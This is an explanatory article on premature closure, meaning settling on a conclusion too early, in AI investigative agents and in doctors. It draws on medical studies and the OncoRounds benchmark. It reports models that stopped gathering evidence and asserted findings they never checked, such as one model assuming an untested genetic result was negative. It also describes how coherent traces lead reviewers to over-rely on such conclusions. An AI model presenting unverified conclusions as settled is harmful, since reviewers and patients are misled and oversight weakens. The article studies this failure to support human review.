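# Premature closure in AI investigative agents and its effect on human oversight

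## What is premature closure, and why does it matter when an AI investigates?

Premature closure is the error of settling on one explanation before the evidence justifies it. The term comes from research on medical diagnosis, where it is one of the most common causes of error. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) defines it with the saying "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops."

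Investigative agents can make the same error. These are AI models that choose what evidence to gather, step by step, and then report a cause or diagnosis. They may investigate an illness, a website outage, or odd behaviour in another AI model. Each possible explanation is a hypothesis, and the one the agent finally reports is its conclusion. The reviewer is the person who checks that conclusion and can accept, change or reject it. Two questions are whether investigative agents close too early and what a reviewer should see to catch it when they do.

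An agent that is good at finding causes can still misjudge when it has found one. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave AI models the files of real investigations, mostly into transport accidents and vehicle defects, and let them either close each case or leave it open. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but it also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. In one of these, a small aircraft failed twice to climb, and on the third takeoff it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The investigators attributed the accident to a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons". Gemini closed the case, although it wrote that the precise mechanical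 reason could not be determined.

### The loop and its exit

Many investigative agents work in a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced for language models. The model writes a thought in ordinary language, takes an action, such as a search or a database query, and receives an observation, which is whatever the action returned. It then repeats the cycle with another thought. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is called the trace.

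A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the text that the model reads before its next step. If the agent writes a hypothesis at step two, it reads that hypothesis again at step three. Mehta and Datta (2026) point out in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that a wrong early choice can steer every later tool call.

In ReAct, the agent ends the loop with an action called "finish", which returns an answer. Designers usually add a limit as well. Mehta and Datta's agents, for example, ran until they called "finish" or reached 25 steps. A step limit ends a run regardless of the evidence, so only "finish" reflects the agent's judgement that it has seen enough.

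It matters whether an agent can finish without reaching a conclusion. Yao and colleagues' agent could finish an encyclopedia question only by answering it, although in a separate fact-checking task "not enough info" was a permitted answer. Bi and colleagues give their agents a similar option in every case. The agents have up to 15 turns and end with either "case closed", followed by a cause and the evidence for it, or "case not closed", followed by what the evidence establishes, what is missing and a provisional assessment.

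### A failed checkout

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's checkout service fails, and the page times out when customers press "pay". The engineer on call asks an AI agent to do a root cause analysis, which means finding the original fault behind the failure.

The agent sees high memory use on the checkout servers and attributes it to a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. It pulls a second memory graph, which shows a steady climb, and then stops investigating. It reports a memory leak in the checkout service and recommends restarting the service and fixing the code.

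The actual cause is a database lock. Another program has reserved the table of orders so that nothing else can change it, and has failed to release it. Every payment needs that table, so every payment request waits, and each waiting request takes up memory. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, makes the general point that more requests in progress consume more memory. The memory reading was accurate, but the high memory use was a symptom of the lock.

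This trap is common in real systems, because a fault in one component can spread through several others before anything visibly breaks. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 reasoning failures in AI agents that do root cause analysis, and the checkout agent shows two of them. In the first, an agent fixes on one explanation, such as "high memory usage", and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. In the second, an agent blames the component that recorded a symptom and never traces the fault to its origin.

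The mistake is easy to make because both hypotheses predict the same graph. A leak would push memory up, and so would a growing queue of stuck payments. A third memory graph would have added very little, but one database query for which requests were waiting, and for what, would have shown which hypothesis was right. Doctors guard against this mistake with a differential, a list of the hypotheses they still consider possible, usually ranked. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019) describes two interacting steps in building one: generating hypotheses, which is mostly fast pattern-matching, and evaluating them against each other, which is slower. The checkout agent generated only one hypothesis, so it had nothing to compare it with.

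### Anchoring, search satisficing and premature closure

Two other errors sit close to premature closure, and small changes to the checkout case pull them apart.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early hypothesis or cue when later evidence arrives. Suppose the agent does query the database and finds forty payments waiting on one lock. If it then writes that the leak must have slowed the checkout service so much that its database requests are piling up, it has anchored. It found the decisive evidence but interpreted it to fit its early hypothesis, the leak.

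Search satisficing means ending the search for evidence after finding one plausible hypothesis. In the original version, the leak looked like a good enough explanation, so the agent never queried the database.

Premature closure means committing to a conclusion too early. Satisficing and anchoring can each lead to it, but neither has to. An agent that stops after the memory graphs and reports "possibly a leak; database not checked" has satisficed, but it hasn't committed to a conclusion. An agent anchored on memory might pull memory graphs for another twenty steps without concluding anything.

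Observers can score the three separately in people. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) watched first-year doctors handle 70 simulated emergencies and found premature closure more often in sessions where they also found anchoring. This is only an association in a small pilot study, but it fits the idea that fixing on one feature early makes it easier to stop early. Premature closure did not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. The assessors marked it in 78.6% of the sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70.

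Authors use these terms differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists the three errors side by side and calls the second "satisfaction of search", while *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* treats search satisficing as a subtype of premature closure. Prakash and colleagues define it as no longer looking for additional diagnoses, causes or complications after finding one. Riddell and colleagues use "anchoring" for a failure to explore alternatives, and count a failure to revise a contradicted claim separately. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure in language models more broadly, as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which includes a chatbot giving a patient specific advice when it should have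 asked a question or refused.

### When stopping early is a mistake

No investigation gathers all the evidence. Checks take time, and the shop loses sales while the agent runs them. Stopping early is an error only if further checks would have been worth the time and lost sales.

In decision theory, a person should keep searching only while further information is worth more than it costs. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this rule to people who read through search results before making a decision, such as patent examiners looking for earlier inventions.

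Suppose the checkout failure has only two possible causes, the leak and the lock, and the agent is 80% confident in the leak. The agent loses 10 points for a wrong conclusion and none for a right one. Querying the database always reveals the true cause, but the agent loses 1 point for doing it. If it reports the leak now, it has a 20% chance of losing 10 points, an average loss of 2. If it queries the database first, it loses only 1, so it should continue investigating.

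At 95% confidence the average loss from reporting at once is 5% of 10, or 0.5. Paying 1 to save 0.5 is a bad bargain, so the agent should stop. The two options break even at 90%. In general, with confidence *p* in the leading hypothesis, a cost *L* for a wrong conclusion and a cost *c* for a perfect check, the check is worth running when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the expected value of perfect information. It is how much better the decision would turn out, on average, if the agent knew the truth beforehand. No real check can be worth more than this. Most checks are imperfect, so Fletcher and Stevenson multiply this value by the probability that the next item will be relevant to the decision, and the agent continues only if the product exceeds the cost. If the database query had a 40% chance of showing anything useful, its value at 80% confidence would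 be at most 0.8, and the agent should stop after all.

Whether a stop is premature also depends on the stakes. Suppose the loss from a wrong conclusion is 100, because the shop will spend the night repairing working code while payments keep failing. At 95% confidence, the perfect check is now worth 5, so the agent should run it. Stopping without it would be premature, even though the same evidence and confidence justified stopping when the loss was 10.

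We therefore can't tell from a final accuracy score whether an agent closed too early. An agent that reports the leak at 80% confidence when a perfect check is available for 1 has closed prematurely even if the leak is real, while one that stops at 95% and is wrong may have been unlucky.

All of this assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 95% confident in cases where it is right only 80% of the time will skip a check worth twice its price, because by its own estimate the check isn't worthwhile. Telling an agent what its checks cost doesn't seem to be enough either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) documents the opposite error, in which agents keep querying after judging the evidence useless. Stating the price of each query in the prompt stopped the excess searching in one model, but the model then answered almost every question regardless of the evidence,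 so its decision to stop still did not depend on what it had found.

### What reaches the reviewer

The checkout agent's report goes to the engineer on call. It contains two graphs of rising memory, a plausible account of how a leak would slow payments, and a remedy. The report describes the evidence accurately, but the agent never ran the database query, so the trace has no entry for it. To notice the gap, the engineer would have to think of the lock herself and then check the trace to see whether the agent had looked for one.

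Yao and colleagues listed readable traces as an advantage of their method because people can inspect the reasoning behind each action. Inspection helps people find bad steps more than missing ones. Mehta and Datta warn that a run can look coherent whether or not its first interpretation of the problem was right. Running the agent again doesn't reliably solve this either. Mehta and Datta had a model answer each question ten times, and on 21 of the 94 questions in their main analysis, at least 60% of the answers agreed but at most 20% were correct.

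The remedy may even seem to confirm the conclusion. When the engineer restarts the checkout service, the waiting requests vanish and memory use drops. It will climb again while the lock remains, but for a few minutes the leak looks proven. Newman-Toker describes a similar medical case. A 44-year-old man had headaches, trouble finding words and masses in his brain, and a biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made that the provisional diagnosis and gave him steroids, and he felt better. But steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so his improvement was weak evidence of vasculitis. Over the following months, the doctors came to treat the diagnosis as certain, and so did the notes, even though repeated scans showed the masses growing. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain cancer. The pathologist's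 doubts about the first biopsy had never properly reached the treating team, and the team had not passed on its own doubts.

The engineer is in the position of a doctor who picks up those notes later, but because a machine wrote them, there is also a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Restarting the service would be an error of commission, and never looking at the database would be an error of omission. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems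 be able to stay aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

Fluent writing may make this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation, especially from a language model, reduces the effort people put into coming up with another interpretation. Measuring the size of this effect would take experiments on reviewers. But the engineer knows what an hour of failed payments costs the shop, and the agent may not. If the report showed that a lock was still possible and that nobody had checked for one, she could weigh that cost herself and decide that one more query is worth running.

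## Why do human diagnosticians settle too early?

Much of the research on premature closure reviews cases that doctors got wrong. For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 such cases from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

The researchers studied each record, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to the error. In seven cases they found nobody at fault. The other 93 had 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Some were system failures, such as poor communication, and others were cognitive, arising from how the doctor thought about the case. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* describes this classification, which divides the cognitive factors into faulty knowledge, faulty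 data collection and faulty synthesis (poor processing of the information). Faulty synthesis was the most common, and premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty knowledge was rare.

Premature closure can be the most common cause of diagnostic error and still account for a minority of errors, and estimates of its share differ greatly. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, an analysis of 30 emergency department cases, found 168 biases, of which ten (6%) were premature closure. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) sorted 304 wrong diagnoses by 88 students, using a version of Graber's categories. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, give closure's share in that study as 10% and name inadequate skills and knowledge among the main causes. Prakash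 and colleagues' figure of 78.6% is far higher, partly because they also counted sessions that ended in the right diagnosis.

The cognitive autopsy also recorded the order in which biases appeared in each case. Anchoring came earliest, at an average position of 1.7, while search satisficing averaged 3.0 and premature closure 3.9. This fits a sequence in which a doctor fixes on an early cue, stops looking and then commits to a diagnosis. But the analysts reconstructed each sequence after the diagnosis had failed, so the order may partly reflect how people recount such failures.

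### Fast and slow reasoning

The usual explanation for premature closure comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning based on pattern recognition from slow, deliberate reasoning. In 2009 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry turned this theory into a model of diagnosis, which *The complex phenomenon of dysrational antibiotics prescribing decisions in German primary healthcare* reproduces. In the model, fast reasoning supplies a diagnosis if the doctor recognises the illness, and otherwise the doctor has to work through the case slowly. With enough repetition, doctors come to recognise illnesses they once had to work through slowly. Either kind of reasoning can override the other before the doctor reaches a final diagnosis.

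Fast reasoning is usually right, which is why doctors rely on it. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, note that doctors have practised most clinical behaviour so thoroughly that it runs automatically. They see a danger in cases that look familiar, where a doctor feels comfortable and may become overconfident. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, give the example of a patient who becomes breathless after an operation. The doctor diagnoses a blood clot in the lung because surgery raises the risk of one, but the patient has fluid in the lungs, which a more detailed examination would have shown.

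Fast recognition explains where a doctor's first hypothesis comes from, but it doesn't fully explain why the doctor fails to check it. *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning* (Norman and Eva, 2010) described a consensus at the time that most diagnostic errors come from cognitive biases, usually in fast thinking. Chew and colleagues report a belief that premature closure, too, is more common in fast thinking than in slow. That isn't obvious, because gathering evidence and weighing it against several hypotheses is slow work, and closure is a failure to finish it.

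### Planting a wrong idea

Reviews of old cases can't show that an early hypothesis caused an error. Experiments can, because the researchers decide who gets the misleading information.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases to diagnose. In some versions they added a detail that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, one patient with abdominal pain and signs of a scarred liver had also had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. Each student saw four cases without such a detail, four with it at the start and four with it at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and a computer recorded how long the student spent on each.

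Timing the students was meant to distinguish between two explanations. They should spend less time on the rest of the case if a distracting detail makes them accept a diagnosis early, and more if it makes them weigh two diagnoses against each other.

| | No distracting detail | Detail at the start | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Wrong diagnoses that matched the detail | 13% | 33% | 30% |
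| Seconds per word | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Students spent about 11% less time per word when the detail came at the start than when there was no detail. The drop was largest, about 16%, on the physical examination, which came straight after the history. Al Essa and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to measure premature closure directly.

The result suggests, but doesn't show, that closure caused the errors. Students made almost as many matching errors when the detail came at the end, with no significant drop in time, so they could make the same mistake without hurrying. The analysis also compares averages, so it doesn't show that the students who sped up were the ones who made the errors. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students who read on only to confirm their first idea might have produced the same pattern. The researchers also told students to work as quickly as possible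 because "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged the behaviour the study set out to measure.

An earlier experiment by an overlapping team found the opposite effect on time. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, showed 62 hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) cases that included two particular diseases, such as hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease. The residents then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled those two diseases but were something else. They took about four seconds longer per case when they had just seen a similar-looking disease. The two results may both be right, because in this experiment the misleading cue came from an earlier patient and the participants were qualified doctors. But together they rule out short reading times as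 a general test for bias.

Meyer and colleagues' trial was closer to real practice. In it, 156 medical students examined a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and answered questions through a speaker. It simulated a patient having a heart attack, and only one remark differed between the three groups of students. The patient told one group that his family doctor considered his condition an emergency, another that she suspected a heart attack, and the third that she suspected a pulmonary embolism, the same kind of clot as in Royce's example.

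Of the 52 students who heard no diagnosis, 48 recognised the heart attack, compared with only 14 of the 52 who heard the family doctor's wrong diagnosis of an embolism. In the second group, 31 gave embolism as their own diagnosis. The second group had an extra minute to allow for checking the family doctor's idea, but they asked no more questions than the first group, and typically only one was specifically about an embolism. The suggested diagnosis also affected which tests they requested. Twenty-two asked for a blood test for clots, which nobody in the first group did, and only 4 asked for a blood test for heart damage, against 14 in the first group.

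Meyer and colleagues then repeated the trial with 44 physicians. Without a suggested diagnosis, 20 of 21 were right. When given the wrong diagnosis, 15 of 23 were right and six repeated the suggested diagnosis of embolism. The researchers stopped this part early because the difference had already passed their threshold, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects. More encouragingly, six of the eight physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis had ordered an electrocardiogram, compared with 14 of the 38 students who were wrong. This recording of the heart's electrical activity would probably have exposed the mistake.

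The trial can't separate premature closure from anchoring, and Meyer and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of several biases. Trusting the family doctor was partly reasonable, because a colleague's diagnosis is evidence. The students' mistake was giving it so much weight when a few questions about the pain could have tested it. Like the checkout agent with its second memory graph, they kept investigating without asking what evidence would distinguish the two hypotheses.

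### Bad habits or missing knowledge?

Researchers on both sides of the main dispute accept that doctors close too early. They disagree about the cause.

Royce and colleagues blame faulty reasoning. They cite an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts, 20% of which involved a diagnostic error. Reviewers found a lapse in reasoning in 73% of these diagnostic cases, or about 15% of all the cases. They attributed only 3% of all the cases to a lack of knowledge, so lapses in reasoning were about five times as common.

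Royce and colleagues also describe an experiment by Krupat and colleagues in which contradictory information arrived halfway through each of four cases. Senior physicians were no more accurate than residents or students, and they tended to stick with their first impressions. If accuracy depended only on knowledge, the senior physicians should have done better.

The other side argues that reviewers can see what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. Mamede and colleagues take an example from Graber's study, in which a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white blood cell count. But the count was stable, and the patient had a bone marrow disorder. Graber's team classified the error as faulty reasoning because the doctor had given one finding too much weight. But if the doctor knew about the disorder and didn't know that it could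 raise the count, the faulty reasoning came from a gap in knowledge.

Mamede and colleagues tested how well their 62 residents knew the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases, giving them at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to a disease. Across four cases that resembled diseases they had just seen, the less knowledgeable half misdiagnosed a case as one of those earlier diseases 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for the more knowledgeable half. Both halves spent about the same time on the cases, so extra deliberation doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways. Even in the less knowledgeable half, the increase in errors after seeing a look-alike was not quite statistically significant.

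Missing knowledge alone doesn't easily explain the results of Meyer's trial. Students were randomly assigned to hear the wrong diagnosis or not, and those who heard none almost always recognised the heart attack. Students who had shown in a questionnaire that they knew the typical features of heart attack pain were no more likely than the others to ask the patient about them. The physicians resisted the wrong diagnosis better than the students, which fits the knowledge explanation, but they also had more practice at examining patients.

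Cognitive bias and flawed knowledge often occur together as causes of error. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, which examined how people reasoned through multiple-choice questions, found cognitive biases in 59% of the items and flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth of the items must have had both. Reviewers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to a comparable degree, while *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* attributes errors largely to bias.

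### Knowing how the case ended

Many of the figures in this dispute are in doubt because they may reflect hindsight. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and mark which biases they saw in the doctor's reasoning. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

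The reviewers also couldn't agree on which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 would be perfect agreement, even though they belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and so had an interest in the subject. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so reviewers might agree more on blatant mistakes. However, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* warns that the fuller files of real cases may worsen hindsight bias, because they give reviewers more details that seem significant once they know the outcome.

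Graber's study was exposed to the same problem because all 100 of its cases were known errors, as were the cognitive autopsy and the malpractice reviews. A better method is to review cases without first picking out the failures, so that researchers can see how often the same reasoning faults occur when the diagnosis is right. For *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (2012), Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues had four specialists search the records of 247 patients with breathlessness at five Dutch hospitals for faults in the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and then checked how those faults related to errors and harm.

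Hindsight is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the share of errors attributed to premature closure, but a much weaker reason to doubt that early hypotheses mislead doctors. In the experiments by Meyer's and Al Essa's teams, the researchers planted the influence themselves, so they did not have to guess afterwards what had influenced the participants.

### Is premature closure a bias at all?

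Al Essa and colleagues reject the usual description of premature closure as a cognitive bias. In their view, misleading information leads the doctor to a wrong hypothesis, and the doctor's confidence in that hypothesis then causes the closure. They write that "the biasing information is the culprit". They also think a doctor who knows enough about look-alike diseases would be less likely to be misled.

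Their experiment didn't measure confidence, so this chain remains a hypothesis. It fits the stopping rule from the previous section, because an overconfident doctor, like an overconfident agent, may apply the rule perfectly and still stop too soon. Another doctor might be only 70% sure, know that one more test would settle the matter, and stop anyway. An observer would see premature closure in both cases, but only the second doctor's decision to stop was at fault.

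The explanations lead to different remedies. If bad reasoning habits are to blame, training doctors to recognise biases and to pause before they commit to a diagnosis should help with any disease. Royce and colleagues recommend such training, along with a "diagnostic time-out" for complex patients. They admit that the training hasn't yet conclusively improved patients' outcomes and is unlikely to help beginners who lack the necessary knowledge.

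If doctors settle too early because they lack knowledge, pausing will do little to help them think of a better diagnosis. Mamede and colleagues would teach them the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases, which would require a separate lesson for each group of diseases. They accept that doctors may also need to reflect, so both sides leave room for combining teaching with reflection. If misleading information starts the problem, as Al Essa and colleagues argue, it would also make sense to change when doctors receive it. A hospital could ask them to examine a patient and write down their own impression before reading the referral.

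Researchers disagree about how much haste contributes to diagnostic error. In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, residents told to be thorough and reflective were no more accurate than residents told to work as quickly as possible. If haste caused most errors, the reflective group should have done better. Royce and colleagues reply that the groups differed by only 20 seconds per case, and that nobody had taught the reflective group how to reflect. They add that one case, a textbook example of carbon monoxide poisoning, was so recognisable that more thought could hardly have changed the answer. The experiment shows that a general instruction to be careful achieves little, but it leaves open what better training could do, which trials of checklists and structured methods test more directly.

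### What carries over to a machine

Some of this applies to AI agents only by analogy. Dual-process theory describes human memory and effort, and a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning isn't necessarily using the slow system in Croskerry's model. Agents don't face a crowded waiting room, although their designers may limit their steps. Reading time has no exact counterpart in agents. Researchers can count an agent's queries or measure the length of its reasoning, but such counts can mislead. Among Meyer's students, those with the wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as those with none. Researchers also need evidence from models to determine whether they close early because they lack knowledge or because they judge poorly when to stop.

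The experimental designs transfer more easily to AI agents. Researchers can give an agent a wrong initial diagnosis, as Meyer's team did, or move the same misleading detail from the start of a case to the end, as Al Essa's team did. They can then check whether the agent's later queries could have distinguished its hypothesis from the alternatives.

The warning about hindsight applies to the people who label an agent's errors just as it does to Zwaan's reviewers. Someone who reads a trace already knowing that the true cause was a database lock will easily see premature closure in the agent's decision to stop at the memory graphs. The same person might call an identical trace efficient if the memory leak had turned out to be real. To guard against this, researchers can hide the outcome from labellers, include successful runs among the failures, and check whether two labellers agree.

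## Do AI models settle too early on medical cases?

AI models often commit to a diagnosis while useful evidence is still available, although some published figures exaggerate the problem and others measure something different. Ordinary medical exams can't reveal the problem, because the model gets the complete case and never has to decide when to stop looking for evidence.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called OncoRounds, which has 20 cases of blood cancer and related diseases. A haematologist invented the cases to reduce the risk that models had already seen them in training. The cases are hard, and most involve a disease that has come back or resisted treatment.

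### Blood cancer in three rounds

The first round of each case covers a first visit and basic tests. In the second, the patient is in hospital, and scans and biopsies become available. The third adds genetic results and the full treatment history. On each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan. It has to commit once per round, and it sees how an AI judge marked its answer before the next round begins.

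The researchers tested 32 models from 12 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Opus 4.6 scored highest overall (68.1%) and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest (40.2%). Every model did worst on the differential, where the average score was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. The researchers warn that the differential is also the hardest part to mark fairly.

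Some of the failures are clear cases of premature closure. In one, a 78-year-old man had a fever and a cough, but also growing fatigue and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory results. Its plan for treating sepsis was reasonable, but a routine blood count would have pointed to leukaemia.

In another case, a 32-year-old woman had a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. In the last round, OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS 20B noted in its trace that it needed a genetic test to tell whether she had an aggressive form that requires stronger treatment. It never requested the test, assumed a negative result, and recommended the standard drugs. The test would have shown the aggressive form. Unlike the checkout agent in the first section, which never thought of the database lock, this model had identified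 both the alternative diagnosis and the test that would confirm it or rule it out.

Across all the models, requests fell from round to round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
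| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect). Braitsch and colleagues call this the strongest predictor of accuracy. But the correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would have done better by asking for more. A more capable model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers. Some models also didn't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 requests per round and came fourth, while GLM 4.7, from Zhipu AI, averaged 5.6 and came 25th.

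### Were the models told to stop?

The big drop, from 57% to 26%, came in the last round, which contained the genetic results. The wording of the task may explain some of it. Models were told that this was the final round and that they should give a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan. They could still request information then, but some concluded that they couldn't or shouldn't.

Gemini 3.1 Pro settled too early in the case of a woman whose leukaemia had returned. According to the summary of its reasoning, it considered requesting her genetic results, raised the possibility that the option was a trap, and concluded "I must solve." It then treated a mutation in the FLT3 gene as confirmed and recommended a drug that targets it. No result had shown that mutation, and the patient's actual mutation was in a different gene. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking listed the chromosome results it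 still needed, then took the words "final round" to mean that it should answer.

These are still failures, and the first could have harmed a real patient. But misreading an instruction is a different problem from concluding too early that the evidence is sufficient, and the 26% figure includes both. Requesting information also carried some risk, because the benchmark cancelled a case after too many wrong requests. About 41% of requests produced no new information because they were invalid, asked for something not yet available or needed rewording.

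The first two rounds are better evidence of early stopping because their wording did not suggest that time was up. It's still unclear how much of the missing 43% the models should have requested. Some of those items may have had too little bearing on the diagnosis to be worth requesting under the stopping rule in the first section. Haematologists' results on the same cases would have been a useful benchmark. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' errors to those of novice doctors but report no results for doctors of any kind.

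### First diagnoses that were never put right

OncoRounds also offers evidence on whether models correct their early mistakes. The researchers could compare the first and last diagnoses in 630 pairings of a model with a case. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct in 323 of these, and in 212 of those 323 (65.6%), the last diagnosis still wasn't fully correct. The researchers describe this as pronounced anchoring.

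That description is too strong, because the standard for a correct answer rose between rounds. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a disorder in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells, was enough for full marks in round one. By round three, the model had to say that the disease had become acute myeloid leukaemia and had returned or resisted treatment, name the subtype, and mention the complex pattern of chromosome changes and the high risk. Of the 29 models that got the first answer right, 26 didn't get full marks for the last, but several of those had correctly updated the diagnosis to leukaemia and only left out some of the detail.

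In another case, the expected answer hardly changed. It was a slow-growing leukaemia that had turned into an aggressive lymphoma, and the final version mainly added the stage. The 30 models that were right at the start were all still right at the end.

The rising standard makes correct diagnoses look as if they got worse and early mistakes look harder to fix. Of the 323 poor starts, 216 were partly correct, so a model could add accurate detail to one of these in every round and still count as never having recovered. The results are more encouraging for the other 107, which were plainly wrong. Only 42 diagnoses in total were plainly wrong in round two, so the models must have brought at least 65 of the 107 to partly correct or better, though the total rose again to 73 in round three.

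Braitsch and colleagues also report that incorrect or partly correct diagnoses persisted in 65.6% of pairings, while models maintained correct ones in 49.2%. They write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" at which correct ones were maintained, but the first figure is only about a third higher. The ratio of poor starts that persisted (212) to those that recovered (111) is close to two, but that comparison leaves out correct diagnoses.

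The marks that models saw between rounds also make the results harder to interpret. Doctors don't normally have their working diagnoses graded. Being told that an answer is wrong should make it easier to abandon, but being told that it is partly correct can make it harder. One patient had a rare blood cancer that showed up as lumps in his skin. A Qwen model from Alibaba attributed them to a different disease that can follow a transplant, and the judge marked this as partly correct. In the next round, the model kept the diagnosis, citing the mark in its trace as a sign that it might be right. This is an example of anchoring, as the researchers say, but the test's own marking contributed to it.

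### Good reasoning, wrong answers

The researchers also looked for errors in the reasoning itself. Seventeen of the models showed their full traces, 1,008 rounds in total. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled any errors in these rounds, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50. Claude found errors in only 89 rounds, or 8.8%. The researchers report that search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common types, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that other process errors, a category that includes invented findings, outnumbered cognitive biases.

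The 8.8% error rate leaves out incomplete investigations, missed findings and incorrect diagnoses, because other parts of the analysis covered them. This partly explains why the rate seems so low for models that gave a fully correct diagnosis less than half the time. It also means that 8.8% isn't an estimate of how often the models closed too early. At that rate, the claim that these three biases were the dominant cause of failure rests on fewer than a hundred labelled errors.

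Some of those labels are doubtful. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 correctly diagnosed a relapse of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but missed a second disease. The error was labelled search satisficing, on the grounds that the model stopped looking after finding the myeloma. But according to the comments attached to that label, the model couldn't retrieve the bone marrow and chromosome results because of problems with the test's interface. Hindsight may also have influenced the labels. The labelling instructions were to judge each error by what the model knew at the time, yet many of the explanations cite the correct diagnosis. Zwaan and colleagues found the same weakness in human reviewers.

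Opus 4.6 also scored the reasoning on a scale designed for doctors' notes. More than 91% of the rounds reached the threshold for high quality, while the average accuracy across all the models was 56.3%. Models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning quality as "decorrelated from accuracy". The scores still support the point in the first section that a coherent trace can lack the most important check.

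### Do the models lack the knowledge?

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. OncoRounds can't establish this, because it never gives the models a complete case. Models also lost marks for using an outdated system for naming leukaemias, which suggests a lack of knowledge.

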